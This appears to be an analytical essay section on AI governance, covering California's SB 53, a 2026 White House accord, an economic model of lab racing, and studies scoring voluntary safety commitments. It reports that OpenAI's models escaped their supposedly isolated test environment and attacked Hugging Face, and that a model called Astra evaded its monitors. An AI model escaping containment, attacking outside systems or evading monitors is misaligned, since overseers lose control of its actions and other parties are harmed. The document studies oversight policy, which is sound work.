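The Hugging Face break-in exposed a larger gap. OpenAI's models had got out of its control and attacked another company, yet the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In a letter of 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney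 General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that OpenAI may have violated older consumer-protection and privacy statutes. The attorneys general demanded information in the letter but did not find that OpenAI had broken the law.

Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require stronger security, as well as monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models. The proposal would fill the gap that OpenAI's own accident revealed. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. A requirement limited to companies with $500 million in revenue would spare most small firms.

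### The White House Accord

Federal policy has relied more on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. It leaves open whether to make these steps law later.

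In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) predicts that the accord will not slow development. In Gan's economic model, three labs race through the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each divides its computing power among research, safety and customers. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, but a lab that delays is less likely to win the commercial prize for finishing first.

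The model compares how much safety a month's delay must buy before a lab will accept it. If *V* is the resulting fall in cumulative hazard (the risk of catastrophe added up over time), labs that race stop speeding up where

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the share of the total payoff that goes to the winner, and *κ* how much an earlier finish improves a lab's chance of winning. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *π* at 0.5 and *κ* at 0.075, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%. A racing lab will therefore wait a month only if doing so reduces the risk by about 8.3%. Labs bound by a common rule would take the whole risk into account and could not overtake one another, so they would wait for a reduction of only 0.25%. They would spend 69 months on the transition instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from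 75% to 6%.

The accord doesn't change any of the terms in the equation. Gan accepts that audits might push labs to do more safety work, but finds that labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. One lab slowing down alone would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would, because its rivals would slow only partway.

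These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set *κ* so that the labs would race at an assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

A more important objection is that the model treats safety work as separate from speed, even though OpenAI's safety requirements held up Astra's training for weeks. If auditors under the accord found a serious problem and the board committee insisted on fixing it, the accord would slow that lab down. But the accord has no penalties and no duty to publish, so a lab that disliked an audit could carry on, and its competitors might never know. Gan's prediction is therefore plausible for the accord as written, but it would be less convincing if Congress gave the auditors power to stop a release.

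### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The closest precedent for the accord is a set of eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on these commitments, using a detailed rubric and public information. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

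Because the study counts what companies disclose, a zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security. The company may have had good reasons not to describe its defences, or may not have published anything. A company with weak safeguards can also get a high score if its report is well written. The scores are a better guide to whether outsiders can check a company's promise than to whether the company kept it.

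In a 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues graded the quality of 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still fall far short of the standards of those industries. Some criteria may suit established industries better than a technology whose dangers are still poorly understood, but the gap is too large for that to be the only explanation.

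Rost compared six forms of AI governance and ranked voluntary commitments last, but had too few cases to tell whether the cause was poor design or the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI. Audits like those in Illinois should help if the cause is poor design, but if very capable AI is hard to oversee, auditors will face the same difficulty OpenAI did when Astra evaded its monitors.
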